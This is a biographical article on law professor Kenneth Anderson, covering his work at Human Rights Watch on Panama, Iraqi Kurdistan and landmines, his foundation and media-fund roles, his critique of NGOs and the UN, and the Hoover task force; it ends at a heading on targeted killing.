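# Kenneth Anderson: career from Human Rights Watch to American University and the Hoover Institution

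## Education, legal practice and posts held

Kenneth Anderson is an American law professor who writes about war, weapons and international organisations. He has taught at American University Washington College of Law, in Washington, D.C., since 1996. In the early 1990s he was the first director of the weapons programme at Human Rights Watch, a non-governmental organisation based in New York. He then became general counsel of the Open Society Institute, the financier George Soros's grant-making foundation, now called the Open Society Foundations. By 2010 he belonged to the Task Force on National Security and Law at the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University. Two fellow members became his co-authors, Benjamin Wittes on counterterrorism law and Matthew Waxman on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.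 Anderson campaigned for a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines and, some two decades later, argued against a treaty banning autonomous weapons.

Most of this work concerns the law of armed conflict, the international rules on how warring parties may fight, also called the laws of war or international humanitarian law. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objects, never on civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose an air force wants to destroy an ammunition store beside a block of flats. It may aim at the store but not the flats, and it must call off the strike if the expected deaths among residents would be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying the store. In *Rise of the Drones*, written testimony for a congressional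 hearing, Anderson (2010) maintained that the same rules apply to a missile whether it is fired from a drone or from a plane with a pilot on board.

### From law school to Human Rights Watch

Anderson received his B.A. from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1983 and his J.D. from Harvard in 1986. The Crimes of War Project's *Ken Anderson*, a short biography from about 2000, gives the fullest dated account of the next few years. He clerked for Justice Joseph R. Grodin of the California Supreme Court in 1986–87. In 1987 he was the Guatemala representative of the International Human Rights Law Group, an American NGO, during the third decade of that country's civil war. He joined Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York corporate law firm, the same year and stayed until 1991. He worked in tax law there, according to the Carnegie Council's *Kenneth Anderson*, and did pro bono work for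 Human Rights Watch before taking a job with it.

Accounts differ on when that job began. The Carnegie Council dates his appointment as head of the arms division to 1991, and the Crimes of War Project dates his directorship to 1992–1994. The best evidence is Human Rights Watch's own *The Arms Project*, which dates from the programme's first months. According to that document, the organisation formed the Arms Project in September 1992 with a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation, and Anderson was the director, with one staff associate, Barbara Baker. He therefore cannot have headed the programme in 1991. The earlier date may reflect the year he left the law firm, or his work for Human Rights Watch before it had a weapons programme.

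His title also varies between sources because Human Rights Watch renamed the programme the Arms Division, the name it uses in the *Arms* chapter of a later annual report. Biographies that call Anderson director of the Arms Division, including those he attached to his testimony, refer to the same post.

The Crimes of War Project's biography is the only source for Anderson's departure as director in 1994, though nothing contradicts it. He was still in charge when Human Rights Watch described the programme's work in 1993, and by then had a staff of five in New York and Washington. Human Rights Watch's account of the following year names no director.

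From 1993 to 1995, Anderson held the John Harvey Gregory lectureship on world organization at Harvard Law School, starting while he was at Human Rights Watch and continuing after he left. He also published in law journals while still in practice. His article on the fall of Yugoslavia and American multiculturalism came out in 1993, his first full year of tracing arms supplies and campaigning against landmines.

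### The Open Society Institute

A general counsel is an organisation's chief in-house lawyer, who advises the managers and the board, settles the terms of contracts, sees that the organisation obeys the law and hires outside lawyers when needed. At a foundation, many of those contracts are grant agreements, and much of the law is tax law, since an American charity can lose its tax exemption if it spends money on the wrong things. Anderson was a natural candidate because he had been a tax associate and had just run a human rights programme.

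According to an Open Society Foundations report, Soros had built a network of foundations in many countries. The institute, Anderson's client, administered programmes in fields such as public health and media from its offices in New York and Budapest, and the national foundations helped to carry them out. Anderson worked from New York. None of his published biographies describes particular matters he handled, so this account of his duties is limited to his title and the nature of the organisation.

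Anderson appears to have been general counsel of the institute from roughly 1994 to 1996, but these dates are inferred, since no account gives the month or year he started or left. The biography attached to *Drones II* (Anderson 2010), his testimony for a second hearing a month after the first, places the post after Human Rights Watch, which he left in 1994, and before American University, where he arrived in 1996. The Crimes of War Project, however, lists his jobs as director of the Arms Project and general counsel in one sentence under the dates 1992–1994, which read literally means he held both at once. That sentence is garbled, with a stray "from" in the middle where a date may have dropped out, so Anderson's own sequence deserves more trust.

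Aryeh Neier, whom Anderson knew, became president of the institute in 1993, according to the Columbia Center for Oral History Research's *Open Society Foundations and the global struggle for democracy and justice*. Neier also sat on the Arms Project's international advisory committee that year. There is no record of whether he recruited Anderson. Anderson kept his ties to the institute and Human Rights Watch after he moved to the university. In about 2000 he was special counsel to the institute and an adviser to its project on mines, and he sat on the advisory board of the Human Rights Watch division he had once directed.

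### The Media Development Loan Fund

Anderson's longest commitment outside the university was to the Media Development Loan Fund, a non-profit that finances independent news organisations and is now called the Media Development Investment Fund. Its founder, Sasa Vucinic, had been editor-in-chief of Radio B-92, an independent station in Belgrade, from 1990 to 1993. Anderson chaired the board from 1997 to 2009, according to the Rift Valley Institute, a research organisation concerned with eastern Africa whose American board he joined in 2006. In *Stepping Down as the Board Chair of the Media Development Loan Fund*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he wrote that he had been with the fund from its founding and had spent fifteen years on the board, twelve of them as chair. By that count he would have joined the board in about 1994, near the time he probably began working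 for Soros.

The fund lends to newspapers, broadcasters and websites, or buys shares in them, in countries with a history of repressing the press. It charges less than a commercial lender would and also gives business advice. Its clients must produce a fair amount of straight news reporting. In *Media Development Loan Fund* (2009), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Anderson called it in essence a "non-profit, mission-driven private equity fund". Unlike an ordinary media charity, which gives grants, the fund can lend the same money again if the borrower survives to repay it, so the board has to judge a newspaper's accounts as well as its journalism. Anderson wrote that the fund would go out of business if it did not recover its investments.

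He put its investments in 2009 at about $50 million, but said the figure depended on how one valued the portfolio during a financial crisis. In *Reinventing the Media Investor*, Podesta (2015) gave a total of nearly $95 million since 1996, across more than 200 projects at 72 media organisations in 24 countries. The two figures probably don't conflict, because the larger is a running total that includes grants and loans since repaid, whereas Anderson seems to have meant the portfolio as it then stood.

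Shortly before the crisis, the fund had sold its stakes in a couple of companies, and Anderson wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy that the cash allowed it to reschedule many clients' loans instead of pressing them for payment. The fund was backing a new newspaper in Zimbabwe at the time. Anderson handed the chair to Bernard Poulet, editor-in-chief of the French business magazine *L'Expansion*. That June, he had written in Opinio Juris that nobody should chair a charity's board for so long, and that he wanted to write as a scholar about development finance and media business models, which he did not feel comfortable doing while in the chair.

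The board drew its members from a small circle. An undated list in Changing the Present's *Media Development Investment Fund* has eight members, including Anderson as chairman, Neier, Annette Laborey, who ran the Open Society Institute's Paris office, and the anthropologist John Ryle. Ryle chaired the Rift Valley Institute and had served with Neier on the Arms Project's advisory committee. Anderson, who later became a sharp critic of international NGOs, knew their boards and donors firsthand.

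### *Crimes of War*

The writer David Rieff, who was also on that advisory committee, edited *Crimes of War: What the Public Should Know* with the journalist Roy Gutman, and Anderson was its legal editor. W. W. Norton published the book in 1999. The biographies Anderson gave Congress in 2010 list the year as 1998, which looks like a slip, since both the Crimes of War Project and bepress' *About Kenneth Anderson* give 1999.

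The book was for people who report on wars or read about them, and Anderson presented the same material to newspaper editors at a seminar that the Crimes of War Project held with the Freedom Forum, a press-freedom foundation. In his talk, which appears in the project's *Demystifying War*, he told them to start with the four Geneva Conventions and the first of two protocols that states added in 1977, which he said was the best single source on most questions. The United States had never ratified that protocol because it objected to parts of it, but it accepted most of its rules on indiscriminate attacks and the targeting of civilians. Anderson also warned the editors not to assume that anyone who speaks about humanitarian law is a humanitarian and therefore trustworthy, and asked them to apply the warning to him.

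### American University

Anderson joined the law faculty in 1996, was an associate professor in about 2000 and had become a full professor by 2010. His public reputation comes from writing about war, but much of his teaching has been in business law. The bepress profile lists five classes: two sections of Business Associations (the standard American course on partnerships and companies), one class on international business transactions, an introduction to business law and financial markets, and one class on the regulation of robotics, automation and artificial intelligence. He has also directed the joint degree in law and business administration.

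His research was similarly mixed. For 2010–11 the Federalist Society, an American association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, listed projects on drones and targeted killing (a state's deliberate killing of a particular person who is not in its custody), robotics and the law, the legitimacy of global governance, and financial regulation, the last with Steven Schwarcz of Duke University. Another project combined his two fields by comparing proportionality in war with cost-benefit analysis, the economist's method of weighing gains against losses. He spent the spring of 2011 as a visiting professor at the University of Virginia. His emphasis has since moved towards machines, and the law school's technology programme describes his recent work as largely about regulating automation, robotics and AI. It adds that national security policy makers regularly ask for his advice.

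### The Hoover title and his present position

Anderson was certainly affiliated with Hoover, but sources differ on his title. The blog Opinio Juris called him a research fellow when it introduced him as a guest writer, and the Rift Valley Institute uses the same title. Biographies in his 2010 testimony and from the Carnegie Council, the ICC Forum (*Profile of Invited Expert “Anderson”*) and Lawfare (*Kenneth Anderson*) list him as a visiting fellow. The Rift Valley text must date from 2009 or later, since it gives the end of his term at the loan fund. A change of title in 2009 or early 2010 could explain the difference, as could careless copying. For 2010, "visiting fellow" is better supported because Anderson supplied that wording to Congress. Sources also differ on his post at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, listing him as either a non-resident visiting fellow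 or a non-resident senior fellow.

He remains on the faculty, as far as the university's listings show. An undated faculty profile, American University Washington College of Law's *Kenneth Anderson*, lists him as a professor and as book review editor of Lawfare, a website on national security law, and does not mention Hoover. The college's *Emeriti Faculty* does not list him among its retired professors; it is also undated but includes a colleague who taught until 2024. His Hoover affiliation has probably lapsed, but its omission from a short profile is weak evidence. A Hoover Institution web page with a 2024 copyright notice does not settle the matter, because it names only the chair of the institution's working group on national security, technology and law, Jack Goldsmith of Harvard.

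## Human Rights Watch: Panama, Koreme and the campaign against landmines

### Panama, January 1990

Anderson was still a lawyer at Sullivan & Cromwell when he went to Panama for Americas Watch, the Human Rights Watch division that covered the western hemisphere. American troops had invaded on 20 December 1989 to capture the country's ruler, General Manuel Noriega, whom the United States wanted to try on drug charges. Anderson travelled with Juan Méndez, the division's executive director. From 9 to 20 January 1990 they interviewed American officers, prisoners in American custody, local human rights groups and witnesses to the fighting. Americas Watch published a report in May. *The Panama invasion and the laws of war* (Méndez and Anderson, 1990) reused much of the report's factual material and added opinions that the two men described as their own.

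Méndez and Anderson did not ask whether the invasion was justified. The law of armed conflict binds both sides whatever the merits of their cause, so even an army fighting for a good cause can break it. In their view, the United States had lost sight of this. It had named the invasion Operation Just Cause, and they argued that faith in the cause had led its forces to treat the technical rules as beneath them.

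Public debate had focused on the number of civilian dead. The US Southern Command counted 202, while critics such as the former attorney general Ramsey Clark spoke of thousands. Méndez and Anderson estimated about 300. They saw no evidence for thousands, partly because the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had located most of the people whose families had asked about them. They cared more about how people had died, since ten executions by soldiers would be unacceptable, while a larger number of deaths incidental to a lawful attack might break no rule. In most cases they could not tell how people had died, because the authorities had counted bodies in morgues without recording where they fell.

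Méndez and Anderson could say most about El Chorrillo, the poor district of Panama City that surrounded the headquarters of the Panamanian Defense Forces. American forces shelled the headquarters for about four hours before ground troops approached at dawn. Fires swept through the wooden houses, some 15,000 people lost their homes and, by a very rough estimate, 50 to 70 civilians died. Méndez and Anderson objected that nobody had warned the residents to leave, which the Southern Command's chief of staff confirmed to them. They did not accuse the Americans of firing indiscriminately, and the headquarters was a lawful target.

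Military necessity, such as the need for surprise, can excuse a failure to warn. They repeatedly asked the Southern Command whether it had such a reason, and it gave none. The Panamanian forces had learned of the invasion hours earlier, and the Americans had not expected to find Noriega in the building. American aircraft had apparently broadcast calls to surrender during the shelling, so they could have told residents to leave.

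Méndez and Anderson concluded that the attack had violated the duty to minimise civilian harm and the rule of proportionality, which they described as a duty to choose the means least likely to harm civilians unnecessarily. Their description differs slightly from the 1977 protocol, which treats the choice of less harmful means and the ban on excessive harm as separate precautions. An attack can meet the second requirement but fail the first. They made a good case that the Americans neglected precautions, but a weaker one that the harm was excessive, because they never weighed the value of the headquarters against the expected deaths.

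Human Rights Watch's *The Issue of Civilian Casualties Revisited* (1991), a follow-up by the division, raised the minimum number of civilian dead to between 280 and 305, close to the original estimate. It also treated the ratio of civilian to military deaths, at least four and a half to one, as a sign of disproportion. This is a weak inference because the proportionality rule compares civilian harm with military advantage, not with enemy deaths. The finding about warnings has held up better, since the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (2018) also concluded that the United States had not done enough to warn civilians.

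The two men also criticised Noriega's forces for taking hostages, fighting in civilian clothes and firing from houses, which drew American fire onto the people living there.

The Americans had arrested more than 5,000 people. Méndez and Anderson heard no credible allegations of torture and found food, shelter and medical care satisfactory. The ICRC first saw the prisoners on 31 December, when most had been in custody for over a week. Méndez and Anderson objected that the Americans were treating prisoners of war as criminal suspects. Soldiers had questioned some of them that way, and nearly a month after the invasion the Americans still held Panamanian officers in case the new government wanted to charge them. The Southern Command's chief legal officer, Colonel John Wallace, accepted that this was wrong, and a number of prisoners went free several days early as a result.

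### Koreme

From 26 May to 22 June 1992, Anderson led a forensic team in Iraqi Kurdistan to investigate the Anfal, the Iraqi army's 1988 campaign against the rural Kurds. The army had emptied and razed villages, sometimes after gassing them, and had killed or carried off many of the men. Investigators could enter only because Kurdish fighters had controlled much of the region since 1991. Middle East Watch, another Human Rights Watch division, organised the mission with Physicians for Human Rights, a Boston group. Anderson went as a consultant, before the Arms Project existed.

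Human Rights Watch published the mission's findings in January 1993 as *The Anfal Campaign in Iraqi Kurdistan*, a study of Koreme, a village of about 150 families. Middle East Watch credited Anderson as the report's author and the team's leader. Clyde Snow, an American forensic anthropologist, directed the scientific work, James Briscoe handled the archaeology, and four investigators from Argentina, Chile and Guatemala brought experience of exhuming victims of their own governments. Their task was to collect evidence as if for a court.

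According to survivors, the villagers fled towards Turkey on 27 August 1988, learned that the army had cut off the border, and surrendered outside Koreme the next afternoon. Soldiers picked out a group of men and boys, removed those who looked too young and made the remaining 33 squat in a line. A lieutenant radioed headquarters in Mengish, reported that he had captured armed subversives and asked what to do. As soon as he put the radio down, he shouted at his men to shoot. They killed 27 of the 33, the youngest aged 13. One of the six survivors later disappeared in Iraqi custody.

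The team then compared this account with the physical evidence. It recovered 124 cartridge cases and mapped the positions of 63 that lay on the surface. Douglas Scott, a ballistics analyst, compared the firing-pin marks and found that at least seven weapons had been fired. One had fired at least 37 rounds, more than the 30 in a full magazine, so the gunman had probably reloaded. The positions of his cases indicated that he was closer to the victims than the other gunmen. Snow's team exhumed 27 male skeletons from graves beside the execution site. All 27 victims had died of gunshot wounds, mostly to the trunk, and some of the wounds suggested a downward line of fire, consistent with standing men shooting at squatting ones. The team identified all of them using clothing, belongings and medical and dental details from relatives.

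The physical evidence could not show who gave the order, and no survivor heard the reply from Mengish. Anderson inferred that the order came from a superior because the lieutenant acted on the reply at once and his soldiers did not seem surprised. Relatives of men from another village, Mergatou, also described an execution ordered by radio, in which seven men died.

The team had less evidence about the villagers who were not in the line. Security agents took about 26 more men and boys from a fort at Dohuk, and none came back. The army sent the women, children and old people to open ground near Erbil, where it provided no shelter and no regular food or water. They survived largely because the people of Erbil smuggled in supplies. The team sampled 166 graves in a cemetery beside the camps and found about five children's graves to every adult's in the detainees' section, against one to two in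 the older village section. It also exhumed a baby girl from Koreme whose teeth indicated an age of about seven months but whose bones were only the size normal at one to three months, a sign of malnutrition or disease. At Koreme, Briscoe found that the school and mosque had collapsed inwards. Shelling throws debris outwards, so this suggested demolition with explosives placed inside.

Anderson's report charged the Iraqi government with crimes against humanity but withheld a finding of genocide. Under the 1948 Genocide Convention, genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such, in whole or in part. The destruction of one village cannot prove that intent towards a people, and Middle East Watch still had some 14 tons of captured Iraqi documents to sort. Crimes against humanity require murder, deportation or similar acts against civilians on a mass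 scale, but not an intent to destroy a group. One village could not prove mass scale either, so the two organisations relied on hundreds of interviews from elsewhere in Kurdistan to show it.

The introduction came close to the finding that the report withheld, calling the Anfal a "final solution" meant to make the rural Kurds disappear. In 1993, Middle East Watch published a second volume, titled *Genocide in Iraq*.

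### The soil from Birjinni

Koreme's villagers had met gas attack victims on the road but had not been gassed themselves, so the team also investigated Birjinni, a small village a few hours' walk away. Villagers there said that aircraft had dropped twelve bombs on 25 August 1988 and that the smoke had killed four people. The team exhumed two of the dead, an old man and a boy of about five, and found no injuries. This was consistent with death by gas but did not prove it, and laboratory work was unfinished when the Koreme report went to press.

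The results came in April 1993. According to Human Rights Watch's *Scientific First* (1993), Briscoe had taken three samples from each of four bomb craters. Anderson carried them in his luggage from Dohuk to New York and sent them, still sealed, to Snow. They eventually reached Porton Down, the British defence ministry's chemical weapons laboratory. Six samples contained mustard gas or its breakdown products. The other six contained two compounds that form when nerve agents decay, one of which comes only from sarin. Tests on the graves found nothing.

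Human Rights Watch announced this as the first proof of chemical weapons use from residues collected years after an attack. The laboratory claimed only that, to its knowledge, nobody had previously confirmed a suspected use of nerve agent from traces in the environment. The tests added chemical evidence to the villagers' already credible account. Anderson, by then director of the Arms Project, said on the day of the announcement that the gas attacks were part of a "genocidal campaign", a judgment he had withheld in print three months earlier. Physicians for Human Rights cited the samples again when an Iraqi court tried Saddam Hussein for genocide over the Anfal.

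### From the abuse back to the supplier

The Arms Project applied this kind of fieldwork to the arms trade. Other groups that studied the trade worked mainly from government records, which covered tanks and aircraft fairly well but hardly covered rifles, mortars and mines. Anderson's staff started with a documented abuse, identified the weapons used and traced them to their suppliers. They could then confront a supplier with evidence of abuses committed with its weapons. Human Rights Watch reported that the programme sent researchers to fourteen countries in its first full year. Stephen Goose ran its Washington office and Monica Schurtman was its counsel.

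The programme had two tests for opposing a weapon. For most weapons, it objected only to sales to governments or armed groups that committed gross abuses. It had no objection to a rifle as such, and Human Rights Watch described it as "not a disarmament organization". The second test covered chemical and biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines. The programme wanted to ban these entirely, however well their owners behaved, because it considered them indiscriminate by nature. Human Rights Watch later made the same argument about autonomous weapons.

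*Arming Rwanda*, which Human Rights Watch published in January 1994, is a good example of the first test. The Rwandese Patriotic Front, a mainly Tutsi rebel force, had invaded from Uganda in October 1990, and a peace agreement of August 1993 was already behind schedule. The government's army and Hutu crowds had killed many hundreds of civilians, and the rebels had also carried out executions. A consultant to the Arms Project went to Rwanda, Uganda and Belgium to find out who had armed both sides.

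The evidence was strongest on the government's purchases. The Arms Project obtained documents for a $6 million sale by Egypt, which included mortars, landmines and plastic explosives. It was also told that the French state bank Crédit Lyonnais had guaranteed the deal. Egypt, France and the bank declined to comment, but Rwanda's defence minister confirmed the sale. An invoice showed that Rwanda had also bought $5.9 million of arms from South Africa, despite a UN Security Council resolution against importing South African weapons. The charge that Uganda had armed the rebels relied on unnamed sources, and Uganda denied it.

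The Arms Project also published a secret 1991 order under which the government had formed armed civilian "self-defense" groups. It warned that it was dangerous to give automatic rifles to civilians in places where people had already slaughtered their neighbours at the authorities' urging, a passage Human Rights Watch later quoted. It asked all countries to stop supplying lethal arms to either side for at least a year. The genocide of the Tutsi began in April, three months after publication.

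Human Rights Watch says the report became a main source for journalists covering the genocide and added to the pressure on France to keep its later intervention humanitarian. No outside assessment supports either claim, though the first is easy to believe because few others had such documents. Anderson directed the programme that produced the report, but there is no evidence that he wrote it. Some of the work begun under him, including a study of arms reaching militants in Punjab and Kashmir, came out later in 1994, when he may already have left.

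### The case against landmines

Landmines fell under the second test. Human Rights Watch was one of six NGOs that began the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The campaign's coordinator, Williams (1999), writes in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* that it began in October 1992, a month after the Arms Project started. Under Anderson, the Arms Project co-sponsored an NGO strategy meeting in London in May 1993 and lobbied American and UN officials. It had a seat on the campaign's steering committee in 1994.

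Its main contribution in those years was research. *Landmines: A Deadly Legacy* (1993), a book of about 500 pages written with Physicians for Human Rights, contained what Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* calls the first in-depth study of who made and sold landmines. The researchers used American government documents they obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and case studies of seven affected countries. The book is credited to the two organisations, so Anderson's share in the writing is unknown.

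In *International Law and Anti-Personnel Land Mines* (1996), Goose credited Schurtman and Anderson with a "Draft of a Protocol Banning All Antipersonnel Mines", dated May 1994. It was an alternative to the landmines protocol of the 1980 Convention on Conventional Weapons, which restricted how armies could use mines but left the weapon lawful. Armies had laid an estimated 65 million mines in the ten years after that protocol took effect, and governments were due to review it in 1995.

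Goose set out Human Rights Watch's legal argument for a total ban. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians or whose effects nobody can limit. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it, perhaps years after the war, so the soldier who lays it cannot choose the victim. Because of this delay, a commander also cannot estimate how many civilians a minefield will eventually hurt and weigh that harm against its military use, as proportionality requires. Goose argued that the harm from all mines together far exceeds their military use, citing an American estimate that they kill or maim 26,000 people each year, most of them civilians. A flat ban would also be easier to monitor than a set of restrictions and would stigmatize anyone who broke it.

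The argument from delay is strongest against unmarked mines that stay live for decades. The United States proposed requiring mines scattered from a distance to destroy themselves and most others to lie in marked and monitored fields. This would have met part of the objection if the mines had been reliable, but governments that first discussed a failure rate of one in 1,000 were soon moving towards one in 20.

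The proportionality argument is more doubtful as a reading of existing law, since the rule applies to particular attacks, not to a weapon's whole record. It was also hard to argue that customary law already banned mines. Customary law arises from what states do and accept as binding, and at the time more than 100 countries held stocks while eighteen supported an immediate ban. Neither point weakens the case for a new treaty, since its advocates needed to show only that the old rules had failed.

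### The Ottawa Convention

Anderson left the Arms Project in 1994, three years before the treaty. At the review conference in Vienna in autumn 1995, delegates spent almost no time on a Swedish proposal for a ban and could not agree even on modest restrictions, because the convention required consensus. Further talks ended in May 1996 without a ban. Canada then invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa, and in October its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to negotiate a ban within a year.

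Austria circulated the first draft a few weeks later. According to the ICRC's *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, the draft drew on the Vienna negotiations and on disarmament treaties, especially the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Schurtman and Anderson draft may have influenced it indirectly, since Human Rights Watch had lobbied the governments that met in Vienna, but there is no evidence that the Austrians used it. As a protocol to the 1980 convention, the Schurtman and Anderson draft would have needed the consent of states that wanted to keep their mines, whereas the Ottawa negotiators left those states out of the decision.

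According to the Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*, the first article of the negotiating draft bound each state "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. Governments settled the final text in Oslo in September 1997. The campaign's NGOs attended the talks, and Williams presented their partnership with small and medium-sized states as a model for later treaties, a view Anderson later disputed. In December, 121 governments came to Ottawa to sign the convention, which took effect on 1 March 1999.

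## Criticism of NGOs, the Hoover task force and work with Benjamin Wittes

### Who elected the NGOs?

Jody Williams said at the signing ceremony in Ottawa in December 1997 that the NGOs behind the landmine ban were together "a superpower", according to Prospect's *The backlash against NGOs*. Many international lawyers, diplomats and activists thought the treaty had made international law more democratic, because the pressure for it had come from below, not only from governments.

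Anderson (2000), in *The Ottawa Convention Banning Landmines*, rejected this account of a treaty he had campaigned for. He argued that voters can choose and remove a government, but nobody votes for Human Rights Watch. Glasius (2006), in *Does the Involvement of Global Civil Society Make International Decision-Making More Democratic?*, quotes his question, "But who elected the international NGOs?", and his remark that most of them have little direct connection with masses of people. If NGOs do not represent the public, then their supporters' collective name for them, "international civil society", does not describe a democratic movement from below. Anderson also denied that any global process can be democratic. In his view real democracy is local, so the Ottawa process had strengthened a transnational elite at the expense of local democracy.

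In the 2004/5 yearbook *Global Civil Society*, Anderson and David Rieff, the editor of *Crimes of War*, argued that an NGO claiming to speak for the world's peoples at the UN is offering itself as a substitute for an election. The yearbook's co-editor Mary Kaldor, an activist and scholar committed to the idea they were attacking, gave them the opening chapter. Supporters of the NGOs could object that charities and pressure groups within a country are also unelected, yet make democracies healthier. *David Rieff and I offer skepticism about 'global civil society'* (Anderson, 2006) summarised the pair's answer, which was that a group lobbying a national parliament does not have to represent anyone because the citizens have already voted for the parliament, whereas international organisations have no voters.

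Anderson and Rieff thought the claim survived because it gave the UN an appearance of popular backing and gave the NGOs access and status. Anderson called this "auto-legitimation" in an essay he announced on Opinio Juris in *Accountability and Legitimacy of International NGOs* (2011). He also distinguished an NGO's internal accountability, such as its financial controls, from its right to a say in world affairs, which means an NGO with perfect accounts may still have no right to speak for anyone.

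Anderson and Rieff wanted NGOs to stop claiming to represent people, return to narrower missions and accept being judged on their competence. The Arms Project's work on Rwanda would meet that standard, because its value came from the documents it obtained and did not depend on whom Human Rights Watch represented.

Anderson's criticism is compatible with support for the landmine ban, because an undemocratic process can still produce a good treaty. In his summary of the 2000 article, he criticizes the process but not the ban. He was also advising the Open Society Institute's project on mines at about that time, so he very probably still supported the ban.

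Groves and Bromund (2010) shared Anderson's complaint about unelected NGOs but also defended anti-personnel mines in *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation in Washington. They cited a simulation in which attackers outnumbered an American platoon by about seven to one. The attackers overran the platoon every time it had no minefield and never when it had one.

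### Influence and legitimacy

Scholars of the campaign have mostly argued about how much the NGOs achieved. Rutherford (2000), in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*, credited the NGOs with putting mines on the international agenda and then changing what governments thought of them. As late as 1994, he wrote, all states agreed that mines were lawful. Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995, and the treaty opened for signature less than three years later. In Rutherford's account, the NGOs used casualty figures and victims' stories to turn a military question into a humanitarian one, and helped compress negotiations that usually take decades into about fourteen months.

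In *From Outside Contributors to Inside Participants*, a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with people involved, Hill (2008) made the stronger claim that NGOs had taken part in creating international law, a role the accepted theory reserves to states. By her account, they had drafted text, bargained with states and gathered intelligence for friendly governments, sometimes filling roles that states could not fill alone. *Humanitarian Arms Control, Symbiotic Functionalism and the Concept of Middlepowerhood* gives governments more of the credit and describes a symbiosis between a few of them and the NGOs.

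This evidence does not refute Anderson's criticism, which assumes that the NGOs were influential. There would be little reason to worry about an unelected group that achieved nothing. Groves and Bromund cited a survey in which delegates named NGO pressure as the main reason states supported the treaty, and they treated this as a flaw in the process.

Beier (2003), in *'Emailed applications are preferred'*, came closer to the question of legitimacy. He accepted that NGOs were pivotal to the campaign but doubted that it was global. His title comes from advertisements for two jobs at the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in late 2000, which asked for a university degree, strong English and computer skills. Many people in the most heavily mined areas had no access to email, let alone a degree, and so had little say in a movement that drew its authority from speaking for them. Better access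 would at least reduce the problem Beier raised, but Anderson's would remain because an NGO with members in every mined village would still not be an elected government.

Glasius replied to Anderson, using the International Criminal Court negotiations, which ended in 1998, as her example. She granted that NGOs lack a connection with the masses but said the same of political parties, whose membership had collapsed. The comparison is weak because a party with few members must still win votes.

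Glasius has better evidence about the negotiations. The NGO coalition set up twelve teams to follow different parts of the text, questioned friendly delegates after closed meetings and published a running count of governments' positions. The count showed that more than 80 per cent of states wanted an independent prosecutor, which made it harder for a few powerful states to dominate the debate. NGOs also lent experts to small delegations. They made bargaining between governments more open and equal, and could do so without representing anybody. Glasius still concluded that they had made the process only very partially democratic, and she based much of her defence of them on the ethical arguments they brought to it.

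Anderson is right that the NGOs had no mandate from the world's people, but his claim that the Ottawa process harmed democracy is weaker. A treaty binds only states that consent to it, and in most democracies the legislature takes part in that decision. The United States, for example, did not join. His criticism works best against the grander descriptions of the process. According to Beijerman (2018), from the 1990s scholars and international organisations increasingly embraced the idea that NGOs give international law democratic legitimacy, and opposition to it intensified a decade later. Anderson made his criticism before that opposition grew.

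### *Living with the UN*

By 2005 Anderson was applying the argument to other forms of world order and to his former employer. Anne-Marie Slaughter, an international lawyer, had proposed that networks of national regulators and judges could manage global problems without a world government. In *Book review of Anne-Marie Slaughter's "A New World Order"*, Anderson (2005) objected that this still put the networks above democratic sovereignty, meaning a people's right to govern itself through its own elected state.

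That month, discussing the mass killing in Darfur, in western Sudan, he also accused Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International of caring more about internationalism than about human rights. Anderson firmly opposed the International Criminal Court, and he thought that calls for the court to prosecute let governments appear to act without sending troops.

In *Living with the UN* (2012), published by the Hoover Institution's press, Anderson turned from NGOs to the organisation they were supposed to legitimise. He argued that the UN makes contradictory claims to authority. It is the servant of its member states but also claims to act for the world's peoples, and it admits nearly every state while professing values that many of them violate. Its most effective source of legitimacy, in his view, is the hope of what it may become. Supporters excuse each failure as the weakness of a young institution,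 and every new crisis becomes a reason to give it more money and authority. Anderson thought this made the ideal of the UN impossible to disprove. In Opinio Juris' *Conceptualizing Accountability in International Law and Institutions* (2011), he had been blunter, calling the UN "grownup and dysfunctional" rather than a growing child.

The charge fits speeches about the UN better than it fits the UN's daily work. A vaccination programme or a peacekeeping mission has measurable results, and governments sometimes close a mission that fails.

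Anderson wanted the United States to decide separately for each UN function whether to take part, but he did not recommend leaving the organisation. He thought it should always engage with the Security Council, where it has a permanent seat and a veto, and sometimes on the management of the UN and its secretariat. With the Human Rights Council, the UN's main political body on human rights, it should "disengage and obstruct". He considered the Obama administration's decision to work with that council a profound mistake, because seeking compromise drew the United States into weakening individual rights, especially free expression, in favour of the claims of religious groups.

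Anderson also believed that universal human rights depended on American power and would suffer as that power declined. This fits poorly with his advice on the council. If these rights depend on American support, withdrawing lets the governments that respect them least define them, unless the United States can achieve more by obstructing the council from outside than by arguing within it.

### The Hoover task force

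The Hoover Institution set up its Task Force on National Security and Law in the second half of the 2000s, when Congress, the courts and the president were still disputing the rules for detaining, trying and killing suspected terrorists. The political scientist Peter Berkowitz chaired it. Besides Anderson, Waxman and Wittes, its members included Jack Goldsmith and Philip Bobbitt, both law professors who had served in government, and Jessica Stern, a scholar of terrorism. They were to propose laws and policies that would protect the country without giving up individual freedom. Anderson had joined by 2010 and was still a member when his UN book came out in 2012.

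The members also wrote a collection of essays on future challenges in national security, according to a Hoover Institution notice. Anderson's 2011 contribution discussed drone strikes and whether the law of armed conflict applies beyond a recognised battlefield. He argued that lawyers had traditionally asked whether hostilities were taking place, not whether a place lay inside a boundary on a map.

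The task force's successor is the Jean Perkins Foundation Working Group on National Security, Technology, and Law, led by Goldsmith, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in 2003–04. According to the Hoover Institution, the group studies how technology affects national security and national security law, including surveillance, cybersecurity, drones and autonomous weapons. The group's page still calls it "this task force" when thanking donors.

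### The legal case for targeted killing

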